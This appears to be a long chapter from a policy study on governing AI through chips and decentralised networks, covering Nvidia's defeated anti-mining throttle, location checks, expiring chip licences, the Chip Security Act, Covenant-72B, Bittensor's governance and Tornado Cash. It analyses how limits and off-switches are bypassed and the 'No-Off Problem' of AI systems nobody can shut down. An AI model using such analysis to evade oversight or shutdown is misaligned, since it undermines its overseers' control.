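A model needs a chip to run, and only a few companies make chips fast enough for the largest models. Users can delete a filter or retrain a model, but, as Lessig noted, they cannot simply edit a chip. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, tested a hardware limit on its customers in 2021 for a purpose unrelated to AI.

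### Graphics cards that slowed down for miners

Graphics cards were scarce in early 2021, partly because people were buying them in bulk to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners' computers competed to solve puzzles, and the winner earned new coins. Nvidia wanted its GeForce cards to reach gamers, so it announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that the new RTX 3060's driver software would detect Ethereum mining and cut the card's hash rate, the speed at which it works on the puzzles, by about 50%. Nvidia launched a separate line of cards for miners at the same time, hoping to sell to both groups.

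The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February, and Nvidia weakened the limit within three weeks. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, reported that the company had accidentally published a test driver without the complete limiter code. The cards accepted it because it carried Nvidia's digital signature. Nvidia took the driver down, but copies people already had would work indefinitely.

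Nvidia put a repaired limiter in RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021). That month it also extended the limit to three more models. The extension applied only to newly made cards, according to Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, so people who already owned those models kept their full mining speed.

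Outside programmers soon weakened the new version too. By August 2021, one program could restore up to 70% of a card's mining speed, according to Wccftech. Nearly a year after the restricted cards came out, the mining company NiceHash announced that its software had unlocked them completely (TechRadar, *Nvidia's anti-cryptomining GPUs have finally been 100% unlocked*). Ethereum stopped rewarding mining on 15 September 2022, and Nvidia dropped the limiter about a month later. PC Gamer tested one card with the new driver, and its speed on a similar currency rose from 75 to 103 million hashes per second (*Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, 2022).

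Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 could earn about $5 a day in profit. An owner of 1,000 cards therefore gave up roughly $2,500 a day while the limit held. Nvidia was asking these customers to accept a worse product for other people's benefit, and they had physical control of the cards. Only one group of programmers had to defeat the limiter, because everyone else could then use its software. The limiter slowed miners down for a while, but it is hard to tell how many more cards reached gamers as a result.

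The limiter relied partly on driver software, so its defeat is weak evidence about locks built entirely into silicon. It is better evidence that chip owners can have a motive to remove limits. A company that rents out AI chips may resent a limit as much as a miner did, but it has a known address and wants to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips.

### How ready the AI proposals are

Proposals for AI chips often describe finished products and untested ideas in the same terms. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sorted 20 mechanisms by how close each was to working.

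| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, data centre inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks run in software, registers that follow each chip from factory to disposal |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | Tamper-resistant meters in chips, remote off-switches |
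| Speculative | An idea with no clear way to build it | Training runs that start only when several parties approve |

Most of the mechanisms that work today depend on a cloud company or an inspector, while most of those that would act on a chip in its owner's building still need research.

### Location checks

American export rules restrict which advanced chips may go to China, but after a sale officials have little means of knowing where a chip ends up. A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the greatest possible distance in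 kilometres is

*d* = 300 × *t* / 2

If a chip replies to a server within 4 milliseconds, it is within 600 kilometres of that server, and timing its replies to other servers narrows the area. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the reply travel faster than light.

Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than a million dollars over several years. Nvidia's H100 chip already has a sealed environment that could hold the key. If a chip fails the check or stops responding, the exporter could report it to the government, which could investigate the buyer. A stricter version, called region locking, would disable the chip until the server confirmed its location.

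Nvidia already has software that does some of this. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. On 30 November 2026 it said that "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the tool, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The tool combines technical readings from servers with signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, and it covers more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

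Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) also reports that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Such checks can show whether a chip is in Malaysia or mainland China, but not what it is used for, so a chip in an approved building could run any model.

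### Usage reports and expiring licences

Cloud companies record which chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. A regulator could ask for those records now, but they don't cover companies that own their machines. A meter inside the chip would cover both groups. It would count arithmetic operations and send a signed total to a regulator, who would compare it with the company's declared total. A mismatch could lead to an inspection. In a stricter design, the chip would stop at a preset cap.

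The H100 already has counters that could serve as a basic meter. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner, because Nvidia designed them to find faults and people can access them through the chip's own control software. By one estimate, a proper meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, and it would take another four years for enough chips to have one.

Such meters would suit rules about training better than rules about use. European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Running a model takes roughly two operations per active weight for each token. At that rate, a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would have to produce 50 trillion tokens to reach the same total, far more than a criminal running a downloaded model would ever produce.

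An expiring licence adds a penalty that the chip applies itself. Ansari describes a detailed design by a researcher named Petrie, which would work like this:

1. The chip generates a random number and sends it to a licensing authority, which could be the manufacturer or a government.
2. If the authority approves of the owner and the location, it signs a licence for a fixed amount of computing.
3. The chip checks the signature against a key built permanently into its circuits.
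4. Each computation uses up some of the allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops working properly until a new licence arrives.

Petrie would put thousands of these locks on each chip, so that an owner could not get past the limit by disabling one. Ten thousand locks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Another design uses a single guard processor in a sealed case, which erases its secrets or permanently disables the chip if somebody breaks in. A third, milder proposal would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance.

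Intel has used the basic idea commercially, selling processors with extra features that customers unlock by paying for a licence. A customer who bypasses the lock saves some money, but a lock on AI chips would have to withstand governments with laboratories. Ansari quotes other researchers who call remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven".

### Weights that open only on approved chips

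A developer could also lock the model and leave the chip free to do other work. It would distribute the weights only in encrypted form. When a customer starts the model, the chip sends the developer's server a report that identifies the chip and the software it has loaded, signed with a key that the manufacturer fused into the chip. The server sends a decryption key only if both the chip and the software are on its approved list. The key goes to the chip's trusted execution environment, where the model can run but the chip's owner cannot copy the weights.

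Ansari's 20 mechanisms do not include this one, but its main parts are already on sale. The H100 has fused keys, checks its startup software and produces signed reports, mainly to keep cloud customers' data private from the company hosting it. The same protections can hide an AI agent from the person who launched it. In April 2026 Ansari reported that Nvidia's sealed environments did not yet cover several chips working together, which large models require.

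None of this affects weights that a developer has already published without encryption. The lock depends on a secret key, which an unencrypted copy doesn't need, and a processor can't detect that the numbers it multiplies came from Llama or DeepSeek. A single leak of an unencrypted copy has the same effect as publication, because using the copy doesn't require contacting the developer's server.

Governments could close this gap only by requiring chips to refuse any model without an approved signature. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on its own records would then need a new signature, as would a student who trained a small model from scratch. Such a requirement is close to the trusted computing that Lessig feared would shut out open software. Owners could also avoid the check by using older chips.

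A model locked in this way is no longer open-weight. It is more like a hosted model that runs in the customer's building, and the developer can still cut off access by refusing the next key. That could suit a company that wants to sell a powerful model to a bank without letting the bank's staff copy it. It offers little to people who want open weights to study a model or keep using it without the developer's permission.

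### The manufacturer and the Chip Security Act

A government that wants a limit built into AI chips can approach the identifiable companies that design and manufacture them, even if the person running a downloaded model is anonymous. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips at the scale Ansari treats as advanced, and three companies dominated production of the best ones.

Finding the manufacturer is not enough if it can no longer change the chips it sold. In 2021 Nvidia was easy to find, but it could not restore the mining limit on cards whose owners had kept the faulty driver. Hu and Rong would call this an incapacitation gap. A chip that needs regular licences avoids the gap because its maker or a government can intervene for as long as the chip runs.

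The manufacturer also has to be willing, or compelled, to build in the restriction. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that compulsory chip tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm this.

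Foster co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, the main American attempt to compel chip makers. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the Senate version gave the industry 180 days to add location checks to exported chips, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that exporters would also have to report credible evidence of chip diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version on 26 March 2026. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

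The House version is looser. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way of detecting illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department could choose periodic audits of the buyer's premises instead of an electronic check, so the law might not add any new limit to the chips. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, also points out that the audits need not be surprise visits, so an owner who was warned could move chips before the auditors arrived.

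Congress is close to passing some form of the Chip Security Act. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed, and that they expected to release the text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but the Chip Security Act was not yet law as of 4 December.

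Nvidia made its location software compulsory for foreign neoclouds three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced senators at a hearing on export controls. It also created the post of compliance chief, who reports to Huang and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The timing suggests that the prospect of a law partly motivated these steps, although the company may have had other reasons. At the hearing, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

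### Chips that a lock would miss

When any new requirement takes effect, many existing chips will lack the lock. Manufacturers could add software location checks to some of them, if the owners installed the software, but they cannot add new circuits. The House bill applies to chips that cross a border or change hands abroad after the rule takes effect, so it would miss chips that stay with their present owners and chips that never leave the United States.

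The legislation also targets advanced chips and the machines that contain them, but many home computers can run the smaller gpt-oss model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) extends the first survey from training models to running them. It rates the technology behind 15 of its 20 mechanisms as already in use by companies, but those ratings describe large commercial providers. It identifies home computers and independently run open-weight models as gaps in coverage, and finds no mechanism adequate against a government determined to misuse a model on its own machines.

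A government could try to close the gap by requiring locks in consumer chips. That would restrict hundreds of millions of ordinary computers to reach a small number of offenders, and it would give many more owners a reason to want the lock removed.

Chinese chip makers have no reason to build in an American lock, and buyers who dislike one may turn to them. The Chinese government has already objected to the American bills (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, expects the opposite effect. It argues that officials who can check where chips go will be able to approve more exports, and that broad bans drive customers to Chinese suppliers. That may be right for location checks, which don't affect a chip's performance, but it is less convincing for a chip that a foreign government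 can turn off.

An owner also has physical access to the chip and plenty of time to attack it. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in SGX, Intel's sealed environment, since its release. Ansari therefore recommends aiming for tamper evidence, the standard that international nuclear inspectors use, which means that anyone who breaks the lock leaves signs an inspector would notice. This is a reasonable goal for a few hundred large data centres, but the lock then works only if inspectors can enter the building and a court can punish the owner, so it supports an enforceable rule but cannot replace it.

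### Surveillance, faults and who holds the switch

Critics worry that a chip that reports to its maker or a government could spy on its owner. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that location checks protect privacy "without enabling government surveillance". This is a fair answer for a check that only times a signal, since the timing reveals roughly where a chip is and nothing about its work. But Nvidia's software also gathers other readings from servers, and a usage meter would reveal how much computing a company was doing. Designers of the guard processor hope it could one day confirm that a company had followed a rule without showing anyone its data or weights. Ansari reports that detailed checks of this kind still require the inspector to see the customer's code or data.

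An off-switch also gives attackers a new target. Anyone who stole the signing keys could license smuggled chips or block renewals, which would shut down a hospital's computers as well as a criminal's. Nvidia's faulty driver showed that a genuine signature can easily end up on the wrong software. If researchers later broke the encryption method fixed in the circuits, owners would have to replace the chips. The guard processor's designers recommend open-source security components so that outsiders can look for flaws before manufacture. They are confident that some version of their design can work but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

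Ansari's main objection to remote disablement is that it concentrates power. A country that bought chips with an American off-switch would depend on the US government's goodwill to keep its banks and research laboratories running, as well as its AI companies. Some designers would require all or a majority of a group of governments to approve a licence. Nobody has worked out in detail who would belong to the group or what would happen if a member failed to answer.

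When licences expire, the voting rule determines who can shut down the chips. If every government has to approve a renewal, any one of them can shut the chips down by doing nothing. A majority rule removes that veto but lets a bloc of allies cut off everybody else. Designers could make chips keep running when the governments disagree, but then an owner could escape the limit by getting one or a few friendly governments to block agreement.

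## AI networks run by their participants: Prime Intellect, Bittensor and Covenant-72B

A limit in a chip works only if a manufacturer builds it in. Some AI networks instead get strangers to follow common rules by paying participants whose work passes a check and taking money from those who cheat. Software checks the work and controls the money, so a network can penalise participants without knowing who they are. Such networks already train and run language models, and some of their builders say nobody is in charge.

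### Training one model on many people's machines

The chips that train a large model normally sit close together because they exchange information after every step, and ordinary internet connections are too slow for that. Newer methods let each participant train a copy of the model alone for a while before everybody combines the results.

Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, was the product of the largest training run of this kind as of March 2026, when its makers described it. Contributors trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens through Bittensor, a network that pays people for AI work in its own cryptocurrency, TAO (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Bittensor keeps its records on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. It has many "subnets", each organising one kind of work, and this training took place on Subnet 3.

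Each round of training had five stages:

1. Every contributor started from the same weights and trained on an assigned share of the text for about 20 minutes, or 30 steps.
2. The contributor's software worked out how much each weight had changed. It sorted these numbers into groups of 4,096, kept the 64 largest changes in each group and carried the rest over to later rounds.
3. The contributor uploaded the result to storage run by Cloudflare, an American internet company.
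4. A program called a validator scored the uploads and chose up to 20.
5. Every contributor downloaded the chosen uploads, averaged them and applied the average, so that all the copies matched again.

Each change that the software kept took up 14 bits, 2 for its size and 12 for its position in a group of 4,096 numbers. At the usual 32 bits per number, a group takes 131,072 bits, and the compressed version takes 896, about 146 times less. At speeds a good home connection can reach, the exchange took about 70 seconds a round, so the chips spent roughly 94.5% of their time training.

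Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained in the ordinary way on nearly twice as much text. Llama 2 dates from 2023, though. Jack Clark wrote in issue 449 of his newsletter, *ImportAI*, that people would have enjoyed using a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token, training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, roughly a twentieth of the amount at which European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

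Contributors didn't need approval, but each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips, which rules out nearly everyone. An average of 16.9 contributors supplied the updates in each round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run.

Other designs require less of each machine. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes a system for Bittensor that divides a model's layers among participants, much as Petals does, and pays them in proportion to what they contribute. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, train each group of layers separately, so a worker needs only a few gigabytes of processor memory. They tested this on very small models, and in their main shared run the six workers were chips in a single computer.

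### INTELLECT-2: strangers do the practice problems

The American company Prime Intellect divided the work differently. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company started from QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model with 32 billion weights, and improved it by reinforcement learning. The model attempted problems from a set of 285,000 in mathematics and programming. A program scored each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and further training made the model more likely to use the approaches that had succeeded.

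Outside contributors only generated the answers. This work took most of the computing and could run on consumer graphics cards. A central training cluster updated the weights and sent each new 62-gigabyte version to the contributors through relay servers. The transfer took 14 minutes on average.

INTELLECT-2 was open to strangers in a narrower sense than Covenant-72B, because its contributors never updated the weights themselves. It was also less clearly a success. Jaghouar and colleagues reported that it improved on QwQ-32B, the model it started from, but Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cite later tests in which it seemed to do worse. They could not tell whether decentralisation was the cause.

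### BeeNet: renting out idle graphics cards

Running a trained model for customers is easier to distribute across many machines than training one, because the machines do not have to agree on new weights. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, propose a design called the Open Inference Market and describe BeeNet, a live service that works similarly. A customer sends a request to a gateway, which passes it to a participant's graphics card.

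In the full design, the gateway first signs a record of the job that specifies the model, the settings and the price. The worker returns the answer, and both sides sign a receipt. After that, a publicly announced random number determines whether an auditor reruns the job and compares the results, so the worker cannot behave well only on the jobs that are audited. The worker's pay stays on hold for a set period (seven days on BeeNet).

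BeeNet is still an early version, and its operator admits the workers and runs the audits. On 18 October 2026, Lin and Zhang sent it 32 requests, and all succeeded. The experimental requests all went to machines labelled with the same model of graphics card, so the trial shows little about how a varied group of owners would behave.

### What the rules cover

Most of the rules in these systems exist because paid strangers have a reason to cut corners, such as by running a smaller, cheaper model than the customer asked for. The inference network in *Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) also requires newcomers to complete sample tasks before they can rank other participants' answers.

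| System | Rule | How the network checks it |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | Run the right model | The worker sends a fingerprint of the model's internal numbers, and a validator recalculates it |
| INTELLECT-2 | Finish each answer | The answer must reach the length limit or end where the model gave stopping a probability above 10% |
| INTELLECT-2 | Don't pick easy problems | A formula based on the worker's address and the training step selects the problems |
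| Covenant-72B | Make the model better | The validator measures the model's errors before and after applying an update |
| Covenant-72B | Train on the assigned text | The update must not help more on other text than on the assigned text |
| Open Inference Market | Deliver what the customer ordered | An auditor reruns a random sample of jobs |
| Fortytwo | Be competent | Newcomers take tests, and poor work lowers their reputation |

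None of these rules restricts what anyone uses the model for. BeeNet limits which machines may handle sensitive material, but it does this to protect the customer's privacy. Fortytwo comes closest to judging content, because its participants compare and rank one another's answers. They could presumably mark down a harmful answer, but the network rewards them for accuracy.

An audit may even penalize a worker who objects to a request. If the worker's software replaced the model's instructions for a crime with a refusal, the auditor's rerun would produce a different text, and the worker could lose a week's pay for cheating. To avoid that penalty, the worker would have to abandon the job, and the gateway could send it to another worker.

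Prime Intellect and Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, also published their finished weights, so the rules of the training run do not bind people who download them. Covenant AI released its weights under an Apache licence.

### A penalty that needs no name

Many networks require participants to post a stake, a deposit they automatically forfeit if the network proves a breach. This is called slashing. It requires no court, and it works without identifying the owner because the network already controls the deposit. In INTELLECT-2, a worker whose file failed the checks lost money and its place in the pool.

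Whether this deters cheating depends on the size of the stake and the chance of being caught. Suppose a cheat gains *g* if nobody notices and loses a stake *S* with probability *p*. For somebody who cares only about the average financial result, cheating does not pay when

*pS* > (1 − *p*)*g*

If cheating gains a participant $100 and the network catches half of all cheats, any stake above $100 is enough to deter it. If the network catches one in twenty, the stake has to exceed $1,900. If it catches none (*p* = 0), the expected loss from cheating is zero however large the stake is, so no stake can deter anyone.

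Lin and Zhang assume, more pessimistically, that a cheat keeps the gain even when caught, since nobody can take back the electricity saved by running a smaller model. The stake must then be at least *g*/*p*, which is $200 and $2,000 in the same two examples.

Deposits of that size would exclude a student with one graphics card and no savings. Lin and Zhang therefore use the worker's unpaid earnings as the stake. A worker who completes 200 jobs a day and waits seven days for payment always has the pay for 1,400 jobs at risk. A worker who cheats on one job gains at most the pay for that job. If an audit detects 90% of cheating, auditing one job in 1,260 is enough to cancel the gain. If the network doubled the audits as a safety margin, it would rerun about one of this worker's jobs every three days. A worker who completes 2,000 jobs a day has ten times as much at risk, so the number of audits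 per day stays the same.

An identity on the network is only a cryptographic key, so a cheat who loses everything can return under a new one. The new identity has no earnings at risk, so the network audits nearly all of its first jobs. Larin and colleagues get a similar effect from reputation, which participants must earn through work and cannot sell to each other.

Audits can also penalize honest workers, because two machines can run the same job correctly and give slightly different answers, which an auditor might mistake for fraud. More audits catch more cheats but also produce more false accusations. Lin and Zhang calculate that if honest workers will accept losing 1% of their income to mistakes, and audits catch 90% of cheating, the auditor can wrongly flag at most 0.9% of the honest jobs it checks. Above that limit, no rate of auditing would both deter cheats and keep honest workers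 from leaving.

### Why a stake does not deter misuse

In these checks, a validator repeats a calculation to see whether the result matches. An audit would not catch a model writing a letter from a fake bank, because the calculation itself would be correct. The deposit doesn't address this misuse either, because it puts the worker's money at risk when it is the customer who sends the letter. None of these designs requires customers to put down a deposit against misuse.

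The network has even less control over someone who downloads the weights of Covenant-72B and runs them at home. It has no record of the job and holds no deposit, so *p* is practically zero. In principle, usage meters in the chips could detect that a machine was busy, but not what it was generating.

A network that handles requests could raise *p* by reading them. BeeNet would have to give up some privacy to do this, since Lin and Zhang's design keeps prompts and answers out of the public record. Somebody would also have to decide which requests broke the rule. Rerunning a request can show whether a worker used the right model, but not whether a question about pesticides came from a farmer or someone planning a poisoning. Keeping false accusations below 1% would probably be much harder with such judgments than with comparisons of text.

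Deterring fraud would also require a deposit so large that it would drive away ordinary customers, because a successful fraud could earn thousands of times what the request cost. Lin and Zhang can cap the gain from cheating at the price of one job because the cheater saves only on computing.

### Three keys and a firewall

Stakes give participants a reason to follow the rules, but someone still has to write the rules and run the checks. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect did both. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that the services for finding workers and assigning them tasks were centralised, and say they planned to replace them with a peer-to-peer system. The relay servers' firewall accepted only machines in the current pool and could block any that misbehaved. If Prime Intellect had switched off the training cluster, the participants' answers would have had no effect on the model.

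Control over the Covenant-72B run was more spread out, but researchers still steered it. They extended the training schedule when fewer contributors joined than expected. Later, when progress stalled, they reduced the effect of each round's average on the model by about a third.

The run also depended on Bittensor, whose software a few people can change. *Governance*, part of Bittensor's own documentation, explains that upgrades need approval through three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind the network. The keyholders are known as the Triumvirate. Ordinary TAO holders have no vote on the blockchain, and an earlier voting body no longer exists. According to Bittensor's *chain consensus*, only approved computers can add to the ledger, and those with administrative control can change which computers are approved.

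The foundation used its power over the network in July 2024 to stop a theft. Someone had used leaked credentials to upload a fake version of Bittensor's software to PyPI, a site where programmers download code, and the fake version stole the keys to users' wallets. According to the foundation's timeline, reported in The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem*, the thief began emptying wallets at 7:06 p.m. on 2 July. The foundation noticed unusual transfers at 7:26, and at 7:41 it put the network's validators behind a firewall, which halted all transactions. According to Manifold's *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024), that company and another outside team trapped some of the stolen money and stopped the thief from using a bridge, a service that moves cryptocurrency between blockchains.

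If a network's founders can stop it within 15 minutes of noticing a problem, it has an off-switch. Users had good reason to welcome that in this case, but a court could order the foundation to use the same switch.

### Covenant AI's departure

On 9 April 2026, a month after the Covenant-72B report, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of running the network himself while claiming that no single entity controlled it. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports Dare's claims that Steeves had stopped payments of new tokens to Covenant AI's subnets, taken away the company's power to moderate its own discussion channels and sold tokens to pressure it.

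Steeves denied most of this the next day in The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had no power to stop payments. He said he had sold some tokens belonging to the company's subnets, amounting to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams, and that this affected the subnets' payments as any other sale would. He admitted temporarily preventing Dare from deleting posts. He did not answer the claim that he controlled the Triumvirate.

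The departure is not in dispute, but outsiders cannot easily establish why it happened. Steeves's defence still shows that somebody can influence a network like this without holding a special key. When payments to a subnet depend on the market for its tokens, a large investor can reduce those payments by selling tokens.

Covenant AI had market power of its own. It sold 37,000 TAO, worth about $10.2 million, according to *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit*. TAO's price fell 15% within two hours of the announcement.

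Steeves had already conceded part of the general criticism. TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty Search* reports that when he stepped down as the foundation's chief executive, he said Bittensor could not call itself unstoppable while a small group controlled the blockchain. The foundation planned to hand over the running of the blockchain within six months. The article calls central control a weakness, especially now that governments are starting to notice the network.

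Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) describes a new system for governing Bittensor, which had not yet come into force when the plan was last updated in August 2026. Two of the three Triumvirate members would have to approve a proposal, and up to 32 large investors and subnet owners could then cancel it by majority vote within a day or two. If they did nothing, it would take effect. According to the plan, this review will add no check on the Triumvirate until the investors' and subnet owners' seats are filled.

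### The No-Off Problem

In 2024, Long described the "No-Off Problem", in which nobody may be able to turn off an AI system that runs across enough independent machines. Kryś and colleagues cite it and add that people in decentralised AI recognised the problem but had no clear solution. They argue that governments currently have some control even over open-weight models, because running one for many users takes specialised chips that are mostly in large data centres. A true peer-to-peer network could remove that control.

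However, they also found in 2025 that no training protocol had become fully decentralised. In their account, a network can stay centralised in two ways, either because all updates pass through one server or because an organisation assigns the work and monitors the machines. INTELLECT-2 was centralised in both ways. Covenant-72B's contributors each stored their own updates, so it didn't need a single server for them, but it still relied on a validator to choose among the updates and on a blockchain that the foundation could halt. BlockTrain's shared run in 2026 also used a coordinator. The 2025 finding therefore holds for all of these systems, though Covenant-72B came closer to full decentralisation than its predecessors.

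Most of the people who could switch off such a network are also easy to find. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the main start-ups in decentralised AI had raised about $145 million from investors by 2025, so these companies have bank accounts and directors. Covenant-72B relies on Cloudflare as an upstream provider, and machines with eight B200 chips have far fewer owners than home computers do.

If the foundation halted Bittensor, it would interrupt the payments and any training that depended on them, but people could still run the copies of Covenant-72B they have already downloaded. The No-Off Problem already exists for those copies, and it arose from the model's publication rather than its training method.

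### Leaving with a copy

People who dislike a network's rules can create a fork, a changed copy that runs without the original's permission. The code for INTELLECT-2 is public, for example, so contributors could copy it, delete a check they objected to and invite others to join. Nobody could slash them for this, because the original network controls only the deposits inside it.

A breakaway group could use the software for free, but it would lose the other contributors, the customers and the people who trade the old currency unless they chose to move too. To train a model the size of Covenant-72B, it would also need a similar number of chips. The average Covenant-72B training round used about 135 B200 chips, assuming each contributor supplied the minimum of eight.

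A fork of an inference network would need customers to cover its costs. Lin and Zhang estimate that the owner of a graphics card earns 5.6 cents per million tokens at BeeNet's prices. Electricity costs about 7.8 cents per million tokens if the card answers one request at a time, and 1.9 cents if it has enough requests to process many together. Card owners on a fork with few customers could therefore lose money on every answer.

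These losses keep a network together when most members want the disputed rule. Honest workers benefit from audits because cheats would otherwise undercut them, and customers would not pay for answers they could not trust. A fork that dropped the audits would struggle to attract either group. In Lessig's terms, such a rule is close to a coordinating standard.

A ban on certain uses would be a regulating standard, and it would have less support because it would mainly protect people outside the network, while workers would lose paid jobs and some customers would lose answers. A fork could drop the ban and keep the audits, the payments and everything else members valued. Members might still stay with the original out of conviction, or because the fork was too small to pay them, but the network's stakes could not stop them from leaving.

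Covenant AI's departure shows how a split might go, though it was not quite a fork. The company took its expertise with it and said it would continue decentralised training elsewhere. BlockEden.xyz, a company that sells blockchain services, says in its blog post *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) that Subnet 3 carried on without Covenant AI and planned to train a model with a trillion weights. Steeves responded by promising a new form of ownership that would require a subnet's owners to lock up their tokens, so that investors would get plenty of warning before an owner left.

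## Tornado Cash: sanctions on software that its authors could not stop

Tornado Cash is a service that hides the trail of cryptocurrency payments. Its developers gave up the power to alter its core programs in 2020, so they could not have halted it the way Bittensor's foundation halted its network within 15 minutes of noticing a theft. The US government still imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022. Although Tornado Cash is not an AI system, its transactions appear on a public ledger, so researchers could measure what happened when a government acted against software that nobody could switch off.

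### Hiding one deposit among many

Anyone can look up every payment on Ethereum, the blockchain where people use Tornado Cash most. Somebody who knows your address can see what you receive and where you send it. Tornado Cash is a mixer, which breaks this link by pooling many people's money. It has separate pools for different amounts. The pool for deposits of exactly 1 ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, works like this:

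1. The user's computer generates a random secret and calculates a code from it. Nobody can work back from the code to the secret.
2. The user sends 1 ETH and the code to a smart contract, which adds the code to a public list.
3. Later, the user's computer produces a mathematical proof that the user knows the secret behind one of the codes on the list. The proof does not reveal which one.
4. The contract checks the proof and pays 1 ETH to a new address that the user has chosen. It also records a marker that prevents anyone from using the same secret again.

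Everyone in a pool deposits the same amount, so an observer cannot match a withdrawal to a deposit by its size. The user's privacy depends on the other deposits. If the pool holds only one unclaimed deposit, an observer can tell which deposit a withdrawal came from, but if it holds 1,000 from different people, a guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right.

A new address has no ether to pay Ethereum's transaction fee, so users can ask a relayer, an outside service, to submit the withdrawal and pay the fee for a small share of the money. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) gives the example of a relayer that keeps 0.02 ETH of a 1 ETH withdrawal.

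### What the developers gave up and what they kept

Tornado Cash's founders, Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev, could at first change the contracts. In 2020 more than a thousand volunteers helped produce the final cryptographic settings in a ceremony, and the developers then gave up their control. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, explains that after this nobody could interfere with the contracts without changing Ethereum itself. Ethereum's participants made such a change in 2016 to reverse a large theft, but did not make one to stop Tornado Cash.

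The parts around the contracts were easier for authorities to reach. Most people used the mixer through a website, and many relied on relayers. Holders of a token called TORN voted on some of the surrounding software as a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that decides by token vote and usually has no directors or registered office.

In April 2022 the developers added a check on the website to block wallets on the US sanctions list. The contracts had no such check, so a thief could bypass the website and send instructions directly to the contracts. Users of Stable Diffusion could avoid its filter in much the same way.

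### Can a government block something nobody owns?

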